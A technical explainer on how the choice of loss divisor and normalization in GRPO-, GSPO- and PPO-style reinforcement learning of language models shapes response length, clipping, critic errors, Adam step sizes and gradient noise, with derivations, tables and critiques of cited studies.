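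The last row shows that the direction of length drift can depend on the training data. With the same loss, GSPO's responses shrank on ViRL39K alone but grew when the researchers added DAPO-Math-17K, pairing each text question with a blank image. The paper attributes the growth to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require, which would make it reward-driven length drift. LUSPO's responses were still longer than GSPO's on the mixed data, so the optimizer-induced difference kept its sign even when GSPO's drift reversed.

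### Clipping as the cause of shorter responses

According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, GSPO shortens responses because it clips more negative samples than positive ones. The remaining gradient mostly reinforces correct responses, and averaging the loss over each sequence's tokens reinforces short ones most strongly. The researchers set the lower clip range to 0.002 and the upper to 0.0025, so clipping starts at a ratio of 0.998 for negative advantages and 1.0025 for positive ones.

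The paper does not report how many responses of each sign GSPO clipped, but another study makes an estimate possible. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the log ratio of 217,454 full responses and found that its standard deviation grew with the square root of length, as roughly $0.0304\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ gives $0.0304/\sqrt{T}$ for $\log s_i$. With a normal distribution centred on zero, the Meituan limits would clip these shares:

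| Response length | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| 300 | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | 0.02% |

The estimate matches the paper on the direction of the imbalance. The average log ratio is slightly below zero for responses sampled from the old policy, which would increase the imbalance a little, but the difference nearly disappears for long responses.

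An example with four equally likely responses to one prompt, one correct and one wrong at each of 300 and 1,000 tokens, illustrates the effect on length. In the free-control model, the clipping in the table shortens responses under the sequence mean, but at only about 6% of the rate that would result from removing all the wrong responses. Equal token weights with the same average size would cut this effect by nearly two thirds. Small effects can add up over hundreds of updates, so the mechanism remains possible. The spread of ratios may also have been larger in the Meituan runs, since the spread depends on the model and how far each update moves it.

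The idea that a surplus of positive updates shortens responses has better support. The Countdown experiment supports this by tracing the growth in length to negative advantages. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also separated positive from negative updates when training two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It then lowered the evaluation limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.9 points after negative-only training and 1.3 after positive-only training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 5.3 and 3.8 points. The larger reductions suggest that negative-only training left more answers above 8,192 tokens, though accuracy under a limit is only indirect evidence about length.

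Comparing GRPO with GSPO cannot test the role of the divisor, because both losses have the same one. The two losses differ in their ratio and in whether they clip tokens or whole responses. The paper also gives only one pair of clipping limits and describes everything except the loss as constant, so both runs may have used the same limits. If the GRPO run used a token-level limit of 0.002, that limit was a hundred times narrower than the usual 0.2, and clipping would have removed many more token gradients than in an ordinary GRPO run.

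Mao and colleagues provide a cleaner test of clipping. They compared GSPO with two methods that use the full probability ratio, without the exponent $1/T$, and so don't divide by length. One, which they label RLOO, has fixed clipping limits and clips long responses more often. The other, their own FSPO, widens the limits in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the share of responses clipped is nearly independent of length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with the same data, sampling, batch size and number of steps for each method.

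Responses grew early in training under both RLOO and FSPO. Length later grew sharply under RLOO, and much of the extra text was filler, while FSPO kept length moderate on the larger model. Because neither loss divides by length, the difference must come from clipping. Mao and colleagues suggest that RLOO clipped many long wrong answers and so did not discourage them. GSPO clips short responses most often, and models trained with it had trouble writing longer responses, especially the smaller model. Clipping can therefore cause length drift in either direction, depending on which responses lose their gradient.

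The GSPO result does not isolate clipping in the same way, because GSPO also has the divisor. On AIME 2024, GSPO's models hit the length limit more often than FSPO's, but their remaining responses were slightly shorter on average, so GSPO did not simply make every response short.

Running GSPO with equal upper and lower limits would test the Meituan explanation. If responses still shrank just as fast, the higher upper limit could not be the cause. The researcher should also log the clipped share by length and by the sign of the advantage. Verma recommends logging the overall share because a value near 0% or 100% usually means the limits are on the wrong scale for the ratio.

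### Two directions from one divisor

*DAPO* attributes overly long responses to the sequence mean, while *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* attributes overly short ones to it. Both can be right because the sequence mean gives little weight to the tokens of very long responses. Replacing it strengthens the reward's effect on those responses, whether the reward encourages or discourages them.

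An earlier example had one response in ten running to 4,000 tokens and failing, while the rest had 400 tokens and were correct half the time. Suppose instead that the long responses always succeed. The free-control model gives these changes in mean length for each percentage point of success gained:

| The rare 4,000-token responses | Sequence mean | Constant | Effect of replacing the sequence mean |
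|---|---|---|---|
| always wrong | −1.3 tokens | −6.5 tokens | shorter responses |
| always correct | +1.3 tokens | +6.5 tokens | longer responses |

The first row resembles the case described in *DAPO*, where the longest responses were often repetitive and a penalty lowered their reward further. The second row fits the text models in the Meituan study if their longest responses were the ones that solved hard problems.

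Both studies trained text models on DAPO-Math-17K, so the training problems alone don't explain the conflict. The studies differed in the base model, the length limit and the strength of the penalty. In *DAPO*, the limit was 20,480 tokens and the penalty could cancel half the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer. The Meituan runs allowed 32,768 tokens and had a penalty of at most 30% of the corresponding gap, so long correct answers had more room and lost less reward.

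The visual model needs a slightly different explanation because its responses shrank under GSPO and stayed about the same length under LUSPO. This can happen without clipping if the correct answers to a prompt include both the shortest and the longest responses. The sequence mean then mainly reinforces the short ones. Equal token weights give the long correct answers more influence, which can offset the pressure toward shorter responses.

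These explanations depend on how reward varies with length among responses to the same prompt, which neither paper reports. The researchers could check them by using logs from the existing runs to compare the rewards of the longest responses in each group with the group's mean. If the longest responses scored below the mean in the Meituan text runs, the second row of the table would not apply, and learning speed or clipping would be a more likely reason for the longer responses under LUSPO.

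## The same change in PPO with a learned critic

GRPO and its variants compare each response with other responses to the same prompt. PPO compares it with a critic's prediction, which can be wrong, and the divisor affects how these errors change response length. If the critic predicts too high a reward, the sequence mean lengthens responses even when they all earn the same reward. Dividing by a constant completely removes this effect under only one setting of PPO's advantage estimator.

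### Advantages that vary by token

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction of the final reward just before the model draws token $t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. If the only reward $r$ arrives at the last token, each token changes the prediction by

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad \delta_T = r - V(s_T).$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual estimator in PPO, adds up these changes from token $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight:

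$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks the reward for every token of delay. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 1,000 tokens away counts for only 0.37 of its value, so a discount favours short correct answers by changing the objective itself. Trainers of language models therefore usually set $\gamma = 1$. The formula then becomes

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t).$$

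The first two terms are a weighted average of the actual reward and the critic's later predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, only the actual reward remains, and $A_t = r - V(s_t)$. With the common value of 0.95, the reward has almost no weight far from the end. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a PPO recipe from ByteDance, gives a weight of about 0.006 at 100 tokens from the end.

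With a learned critic, advantages can vary within a response. Suppose a wrong 1,000-token response has its decisive mistake at token 200, and an accurate critic predicts 0.5 before the mistake and 0 after it. With $\lambda = 1$, only the first 200 tokens have a negative advantage, whereas GRPO would penalize all 1,000.

Many PPO trainers also whiten the advantages by subtracting the mean over all tokens in the batch and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean depends on response lengths, because longer responses contribute more tokens to it.

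### Division by length in PPO code

Liu and colleagues write the PPO objective as a sum over the tokens of a response, without dividing by its length. In March 2025, they compared this formula with the PPO losses in five open-source repositories: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five normalized the loss by response length, and that the mismatch predates GRPO's publication.

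Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit of averaging the loss over each response came from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into rows of equal length, so averaging over a row divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning the rows have different lengths, so the same operation divides by response length. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had reported that responses grew under PPO, but Liu and colleagues point out that the code for those runs had a length bias too. The growth therefore doesn't show what happens without a length divisor.

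The audit gives one verdict per repository and does not distinguish code that divides by each response's own length from code that divides by the token count of a micro-batch. The function that Liu and colleagues correct computes a masked mean along a chosen dimension. Averaging along each row gives the sequence mean, while averaging over the whole array gives a form of token-level normalization. Anyone using an old PPO run as a sequence-mean baseline therefore has to check how that version of the code calls the function.

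*VAPO* writes the PPO objective as an average over time steps, which suggests that all tokens in a batch have equal weight. The formula is somewhat ambiguous, but even if the weights are not equal, the objective does not divide each response's loss by its length.

### A constant error in the advantages

Suppose every token's advantage is too high by the same amount $b$. With $S$ again the sum of a response's token gradients, the error adds the following to the expected update:

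$$\text{sequence mean: } b\,\mathbb{E}[S/T] = b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/T], \qquad \text{constant: } \frac{b}{L}\,\mathbb{E}[S] = 0.$$

Token-level normalization over a large batch behaves like the constant. The first result uses the same identity as the covariance decomposition, and Schwab gives a general version for baselines that differ between prompts. He notes that the identity also appears in Zhang's analysis of baseline errors in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026). With the squared-error loss that Zhang studies, a positive length weight does not move the zero-loss policy. PPO's policy loss lacks this property, because a persistent error in the advantages keeps changing the policy.

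The effect on length is a new derivation, not a result from either paper. In the free-control model, the error changes mean length at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[T] = b\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]\big).$$

If lengths of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely, $\mathbb{E}[T] = 250$ and $\mathbb{E}[1/T] = 0.00625$, so the rate is $-0.56\,b$. The coefficient of $b$ is negative whenever lengths vary, because $\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$ then exceeds 1. An over-optimistic critic makes the advantages too low, so $b$ is negative and responses get longer, while a pessimistic critic makes them shorter.

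With these two lengths, a critic that is too high by 0.2 adds 0.11 to the rate at which mean length changes. That is about a quarter of the largest rate that reward can produce, 0.47, which occurs when one length is always correct and the other always wrong. The critic's contribution also lasts as long as its error does, even after all responses to a prompt earn the same reward and reward no longer affects length.

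Whitening subtracts the batch mean, so it removes an error that is equal for all tokens in the batch but not errors that differ between prompts. If a critic predicts 0.5 for two prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, it overestimates the hard one and underestimates the easy one. The sequence mean then lengthens responses to the hard prompt and shortens responses to the easy one, so average length may hardly change.

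Whitening can even introduce an error. Suppose the 400-token responses are always correct, the 100-token ones are always wrong, and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but four fifths of the tokens belong to correct responses, so the mean over tokens is 0.3, which whitening subtracts from every advantage. Before whitening divides by the standard deviation, the subtraction raises the rate of lengthening from 0.47 to 0.64 under the sequence mean and has no effect under a constant.

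Making the baseline accurate for each prompt does not remove the bias from length weighting. In his branching simulation, Schwab tried the exact expected return for each type of request as the baseline. Return still fell early in training, by almost as much as with the batch mean.

### Errors when lambda is below 1

An error in the critic becomes a constant error in the advantages only if $\lambda = 1$. If the critic is too high by $c$ at every position, then with $\lambda = 1$ every advantage is too low by $c$. With a smaller $\lambda$, the errors in successive predictions mostly cancel, and the advantage at token $t$ is too low by $c\,\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the error is almost entirely in the last few dozen tokens.

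With a learned critic, the advantage depends on the actual reward if the model ends its response, but mostly on the critic's predictions for the next positions if it continues. An over-optimistic critic therefore makes continuing look better than ending, regardless of loss normalization.

Take a model that either stops at token 100 or continues to token 400, with equal probability, and earns the same reward in both cases. All true advantages are zero. The table, which extends the derivation above, shows how fast mean length changes if the policy controls only this decision and the constant is 250, the mean length:

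| Normalization | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | $+0.56\,c$ | $+0.75\,c$ |
| Constant, $L = 250$ | $0$ | $+0.30\,c$ |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, replacing the sequence mean with this constant removes only 60% of the drift. So if responses still grow after this change, a researcher can't conclude that longer responses earned more reward.

Whitening helps little at this setting. The average error over all tokens is only $0.08\,c$, so subtracting the mean hardly changes the error at the end token. If the whole batch looks like this example, dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse, because the end token's advantage becomes about −4.9 for any positive $c$, however small.

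### Problems the model never solves

When every response fails, accurate advantages are all zero, so this is a good setting for observing the effect of critic errors. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on four olympiad problems it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. The reward was −0.5 throughout, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Responses grew longer during training while the policy loss fell.

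Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth to the way PPO computes its loss. They assume that the loss averages over each response's tokens and that the critic's prediction changes little from token to token. For $\lambda < 1$, the average loss of a response is then roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{r - V(s_T)}{T\,(1-\lambda)},$$

plus an error term that does not grow with length. After a negative reward this expression is positive and shrinks as $T$ grows, so long responses have a lower loss. After a positive reward, short responses have the lower loss. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds.

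The conclusion may be right, but comparing losses does not establish it. The optimizer follows gradients of the sampled tokens' probabilities and cannot lower the loss by changing the length of a response that has already been sampled. The falling loss in the experiment is also weak evidence, because an average with $T$ in its denominator tends to fall as responses grow, regardless of why they grow.

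The critic could explain the growth more directly. According to Fatemi and colleagues, its predictions start near zero, and a penalty for moving away from earlier predictions slows their approach to the true return. The predictions would then be too high when rewards are negative and too low when they are positive. By the derivation above, responses would lengthen in the first case and shorten in the second. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this holds whether the loss is divided by response length or by a constant, so the experiment does not show that dividing by length caused the growth. One way to test this is to repeat the experiment with a constant divisor, which should slow the growth, and then also set $\lambda = 1$, which should stop the growth caused by the critic's errors.

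They tried $\lambda = 1$ on four olympiad problems, again with a constant reward of −0.5. The critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100, and they recommend keeping $\lambda$ below 1. But with $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward $r$ at the end, the changes in prediction add up to $A_t = r - V(s_t)$, so the target $A_t + V(s_t)$ equals $r$ at every position. This growth must have had another source, perhaps a further term in the reward or a detail of the code. *VAPO* instead trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$ because the targets are then unbiased.

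When GRPO trained the same base model on four olympiad problems, every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for departing from a reference model remained. Outputs soon fell below 80 tokens, whereas they had grown under PPO. This is consistent with PPO's critic causing the growth, although the two runs also had different length limits and learning rates.

On problems the model could sometimes solve, responses became shorter under both PPO and GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates between 16% and 37.5%, and length fell as accuracy rose in all three. In a separate PPO run on eight MATH problems, the small model's average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. None of these experiments changed the divisor. A pessimistic critic could contribute to the shortening under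 PPO, but GRPO has no critic. Responses would still get shorter under GRPO if correct responses were shorter than wrong ones to the same prompt.

### The token-level ablation in VAPO

*VAPO* does change it. The ByteDance researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, starting from ordinary PPO with the sequence mean and making seven modifications, one of which was token-level normalization. They then removed each modification in turn from the full recipe:

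| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11% |
| Without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33% |
| Without a length-dependent $\lambda$ for the policy | 45% |
| Without token-level normalization | 53% |

Returning to the sequence mean lowered accuracy by 7 points. Three runs of the full recipe peaked at 60 to 61, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the paper mentions no repeats of the ablations. It attributes the gain from token-level normalization to the greater weight of long responses. It gives no length curve for the run without token-level normalization, so the effect on length is unknown.

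In the published length curve, response length grows more strongly under VAPO than under DAPO. Both methods use token-level normalization, so the divisor cannot explain the difference. However, VAPO changes several things besides the critic, including adding a loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses.

The length-dependent $\lambda$ also makes the ablation a special case. For a response of $T$ tokens, VAPO sets

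$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,T},$$

which is 0.8 at 100 tokens and 0.98 at 1,000. The weights on successive changes in prediction then add up to about 5% of the response's length, compared with 20 tokens under a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. An unexpected reward at the end therefore affects more tokens in a long response than in a short one. With a fixed $\lambda$, it affects about the same number in any response longer than a few dozen tokens, and giving all tokens equal weight no longer gives long responses a larger share of that signal. The same swap could have a different effect in ordinary PPO.

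The run without critic pretraining is more informative about length. In ordinary PPO, the researchers initialized the critic from a reward model, which tends to give unfinished responses low scores. Responses shortened drastically until the model answered without any reasoning. The same collapse occurred in the full recipe without critic pretraining, even though token-level normalization still gave tokens equal weight. As the derivation predicts for $\lambda < 1$, a critic that undervalues unfinished responses makes stopping look better than continuing.

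There is therefore very little direct evidence about the divisor in PPO. *VAPO* appears to be the only PPO study from 2025 to publish results from changing it, and it reports only accuracy. Schwab mentions two critic-based methods from 2026, SAO and BPCO, but his simulations do not include either. A useful PPO experiment would report length under both divisors, hold $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and whitening fixed, and log the critic's average error separately for easy and hard prompts. Without that last measurement, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in length came from the reward, the critic's errors, or both.

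## Changes in effective step size

Two runs with different divisors can differ in response length only because one has learned faster. If training on some dataset lengthens responses under any loss, the run with larger updates will have longer responses at step 500, even if the other run reaches the same lengths later. A comparison of divisors therefore has to track effective step size, which is how far one update moves the policy after loss scaling, gradient clipping and the optimizer step.

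### Loss scale as responses grow

The sum of all token weights in an update is a simple measure of loss scale. This sum is 1 under the sequence mean and token-level normalization. Under a constant divisor it is $\bar T/L$, so it grows with mean length.

If mean length rises from 400 to 800 in a run with $L = 2{,}000$, the sum of token weights under the constant rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Under token-level normalization with a batch-wide total, the sum stays at 1, so each token's weight halves, from 5 times the constant weight to 2.5 times. Plain gradient descent moves the model by the gradient times a learning rate, so replacing the constant with the token total is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 5 at the start and by 2.5 at the end. Because this multiplier changes during training, no single learning rate makes the two runs equivalent.

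If the token total covers less than the whole batch, the scale also depends on how the trainer splits the batch. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports slight variations with local batch size when the effective batch size is constant.

Larger steps can be harmful when responses are long. Suk and Duan (2025) derived a safe limit in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, a step size below which a policy's success rate is certain to improve. They also constructed cases in which overly large steps drive success to zero, even though every update points in a good direction. The safe limit is proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the typical response length. For one prompt with success rate $J$, their formulas give the step sizes below, up to constant factors and a shared gradient-strength term. The last column divides each step size by the safe limit.

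| | Effective step | Relative to the safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\sqrt{J(1-J)}/T$ | $\sqrt{J/(1-J)}$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $J(1-J)$ | $J\,T$ |
| Safe limit | $(1-J)/T$ | 1 |

When length doubles at a fixed success rate, Dr. GRPO's step doubles relative to the limit, while GRPO's does not change. GRPO's step instead grows with the success rate, from 1 at 50% to 3 at 90%. Suk and Duan suggest this growth may explain why training stalls below 100%.

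The analysis replaces each response's divisor with a typical length, so it describes the scale of the updates but leaves out the change in their direction. It also assumes plain gradient steps. All three language-model runs in the paper used GRPO, so they do not test the prediction for Dr. GRPO.

The square root in GRPO's formula comes from advantage standardization. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026) analyse this standardization as an adaptive step size. They expect it to help when prompts differ. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes.

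### Adam and its epsilon

Trainers of language models generally use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. For a weight with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam keeps two moving averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Adam corrects the running averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ for starting at zero, then moves the weight by the learning rate times $m_t/(\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon)$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

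Multiplying every gradient by a fixed factor multiplies $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ by the same factor, so it cancels in Adam's update if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If mean length stayed at 400, Adam would take the same steps under token-level and constant normalization because the factor of 5 would cancel.

Adam only partly cancels a factor that changes during training, because $v_t$ depends on older gradients than $m_t$ does. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, and with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ over roughly the last 20. Suppose a weight's gradient stays the same under the constant divisor while mean length rises evenly from 400 to 800 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's step at the end of this period is about 25% smaller under token-level normalization than under the constant divisor. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it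 is less than 1% smaller. The effect of changing the divisor can therefore differ between codebases that use different values of $\beta_2$.

The cancellation also fails when gradients are so small that $\varepsilon$ noticeably affects Adam's steps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem in networks used to interpret language models. Averaging over the batch often made the gradients small enough for the steps to depend on the loss scale, and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ prevented this.

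Dividing by the maximum response length shrinks gradients in the same way. A model with 7 billion weights and a total gradient norm of 0.01 has a root-mean-square gradient of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per weight. For a gradient of that size, multiplying the loss by 5 increases Adam's step by about 7% if $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, but by a factor of 4.8 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

Adam's $\epsilon$ defaults to $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch and $10^{-5}$ in some popular training code, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models. In pretraining, the smaller value allowed larger early updates. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) found little difference between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$ in small pretraining runs, but much worse results at $10^{-4}$, where Adam began to behave like plain gradient descent.

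### Clipping, the KL penalty and repeated updates

Most trainers also clip the whole gradient before passing it to Adam. If its norm exceeds a threshold, often 1, they scale it down to that threshold. Suppose the gradient initially has norm 0.3 under constant normalization and 1.5 under token-level normalization. Clipping shrinks the token-level gradient to 1, which reduces the ratio between the two from 5 to 3.3. After mean length has doubled, the token-level gradient has norm 0.75 if the norm under constant normalization is still 0.3, and clipping no longer affects it.

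Adam does not undo this difference, because clipping shrinks the largest batch gradients relative to the others. It can therefore limit the influence of unusually noisy batches in a token-level run but leave the same batches unclipped in a constant run. Clipping treats the two runs alike only if the threshold changes by the same factor as the loss. This matters even more for LUSPO and GSPO, because their losses can differ in scale by a factor of thousands, and a threshold that rarely affects GSPO could clip every LUSPO update.

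Gradient clipping also does not correct a bad gradient direction. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a few GRPO runs that trained very small numbers of parameters had gradient norms between $10^2$ and $10^{11}$ before clipping. Numerical noise in the probability ratios had let single tokens dominate the gradient. Training reward in one of these runs fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

Differences between divisors can also persist when both runs use gradient clipping. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) found that, in a denoising setting, token-level normalization gave faster convergence and fewer loss spikes than averaging within each sample first. The comparison does not show whether the relative weights or the size of the updates caused the difference.

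The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. If the trainer averages this penalty separately from the policy loss, as TorchRL does, the swap also changes the relative strength of the two, by a factor of 5 at the start of the example and 2.5 at the end. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so it cannot restore the balance between them. A run with a relatively weaker penalty can move further from the reference model, and its response length can also drift further.

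When a batch is used for several updates, a difference in the size of the first update changes the direction of later ones. On the first update, every probability ratio is 1. If that update raises a token's log-probability by 0.1, its ratio becomes 1.11, which is within a clipping limit of 1.2. An update twice as large raises the ratio to 1.22. If the token has a positive advantage, it then provides no gradient on the next update, so the two runs learn from different sets of tokens.

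Widening the clipping limits to avoid this can destabilize training. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compared limits of 0.2 and 0.4 for GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. The gradient norm had larger jumps at the wider limit, and training accuracy fell temporarily. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) varied the number of updates per batch from one to eight. Swapping the loss divisor at different points in that range would show how much of the swap's effect on length depends on reusing samples.

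### Gradient variance from long responses

The gradient from a batch of samples is a noisy estimate of the average update, and the noise limits how large a step can be. Schwab gives a standard bound. Let $D$ be the rate at which expected reward rises along the average update, $\hat g$ the update computed from one batch, and $K$ a limit on the curvature of expected reward. For a small enough step size $\eta$, the expected gain is at least

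$$\eta D - \tfrac{1}{2} K \eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2.$$

Noise leaves the first term unchanged and increases the second. If the second term doubles at a given $\eta$, the range of step sizes for which this bound guarantees a gain is half as wide.

Long responses add more noise to the gradient because they contain more random token choices. *ΔL Normalization* (He, Luo et al., 2025; later retitled *VL Norm*) models this by treating the token gradients in a response as uncorrelated and equally variable. If each token contributes variance $V$, the summed gradient of response $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens, has variance $V T_i$. To check the model, He, Luo and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to a mathematics question and measured the squared distance of each response's gradient from the mean. This distance grew roughly in proportion to length, and a few further questions and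 layers showed the same pattern.

The model gives separate values for signal and noise in the run whose mean length doubles. The table is calculated assuming that all responses at a given stage have the same length, and it gives the noise as a standard deviation in units of $\sqrt{V/G}$.

| | Constant, 400 → 800 tokens | Token-level, 400 → 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of token weights | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1 → 1 |
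| Multiple of $\nabla J$ in the average update | 1/2,000 → 1/2,000 | 1/400 → 1/800 |
| Noise | 0.010 → 0.014 | 0.050 → 0.035 |

The noise grows by 41% relative to the signal in both columns. Token-level normalization makes plain gradient steps smaller as the estimate gets worse, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Dividing by the constant keeps the signal at full size and lets the noise grow. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) likewise finds that dividing by a fixed length leaves the relative error unchanged. Adam removes most of the difference in step size, but both runs still have noisier updates than before.

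*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) derives the gradient covariance for random rewards, where the average update is zero and all movement is noise. If every response has length $n$, the covariance under token averaging is proportional to $\text{Cov}(S)/(G n^2)$, where $S$ is again the summed token gradient. If lengths vary, the divisor can depend on $S$, so longer responses do not by themselves determine whether the noise rises or falls.

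### The weights and results of VL Norm

VL Norm chooses the weights that minimize the variance in this model. It multiplies the summed gradient of each response by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\,\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{-\alpha}},$$

where $M$ is the maximum response length and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The weights always add up to $1/M$. At $\alpha = 0$ they equal those of constant normalization, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the lowest variance. For the earlier group of four responses, the weights times $M$ are:

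| Response length | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Noise relative to $\alpha = 0$ | 100% | 73% | 72% |

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on mathematics problems with a 0/1 reward. The trainer split each batch of 128 prompts, with ten responses per prompt, into four updates. Every run used a learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. The runs labelled GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO weights in the next table differ only in how they average the loss. All three standardize advantages, unlike the original Dr. GRPO. The scores are the best average accuracies during training, in percent, with a limit of 3,072 tokens.

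| Loss | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO weights | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| DAPO weights | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Dr. GRPO weights | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Original Dr. GRPO | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 83.8 | 79.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha = 1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

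Comparing GRPO weights with VL Norm at $\alpha = 1$ is especially informative about step size because both weight responses in proportion to $1/T_i$. If VL Norm's weights are computed over the whole batch, as in the published code when a single call receives the whole batch, the two losses differ only by a common factor, the harmonic mean length divided by $M$. For a batch with the lengths in the group of four, VL Norm's loss is about 15 times smaller. Its scores relative to those with GRPO weights are +3.6, −0.6, −0.3 and +1.7 points across the four columns. The relative weights cannot explain these differences, so they must come from the changing scale, its interaction with clipping and Adam, or chance. The paper mentions no repeated runs that could help rule out chance.

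He and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's gradients shrinking as responses grow, which they call a "bias". They observed that training with GRPO weights on Countdown was fast for about 300 steps and less effective afterwards. A shrinking gradient would slow plain gradient descent, but Adam would offset much of the slowdown.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO weights also differ only in scale if the token total covers the whole batch. The DAPO weights scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher in all six settings, including two with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On Countdown, both often produced spikes in entropy, while entropy under VL Norm stayed between 0.1 and 0.2.

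The evidence on response length is more limited. On mathematics with the 7B model, length under VL Norm rose sharply at around 300 and 400 steps, and accuracy rose at the same times. This fits reward-driven length drift, but it could also reflect a change in learning speed. The text gives no lengths for the runs with the other losses. Like Hou's study, the experiment includes three of the four combinations of length divisor and standardization, so its length logs would help separate the effects of these two factors.

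In a separate Countdown experiment with the full DAPO recipe, masking overlong responses produced the longest outputs and penalizing them produced the shortest. Replacing the token-level loss with VL Norm, without masking or a penalty, gave the best accuracy, 91.3%.

### The claim that VL Norm is unbiased

He et al. call VL Norm unbiased for every $\alpha$. They argue that the expectation of each response's gradient $g_i$ is the true gradient $\nabla J$, so any weighted sum with total weight $1/M$ has expectation $\nabla J/M$. This would hold if the weights were fixed in advance, but they depend on the lengths, and the policy generates each length together with the response.

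The earlier example has four equally likely outcomes: a correct and a wrong response at both 100 and 400 tokens. On average, the gradients of the 100-token responses only shift probability from the short wrong answer to the short correct one, and those of the 400-token responses do the same for the long answers. Neither average equals $\nabla J$, which raises the probability of both correct answers equally. This violates the derivation's assumption that the two lengths provide independent measurements of the same quantity.

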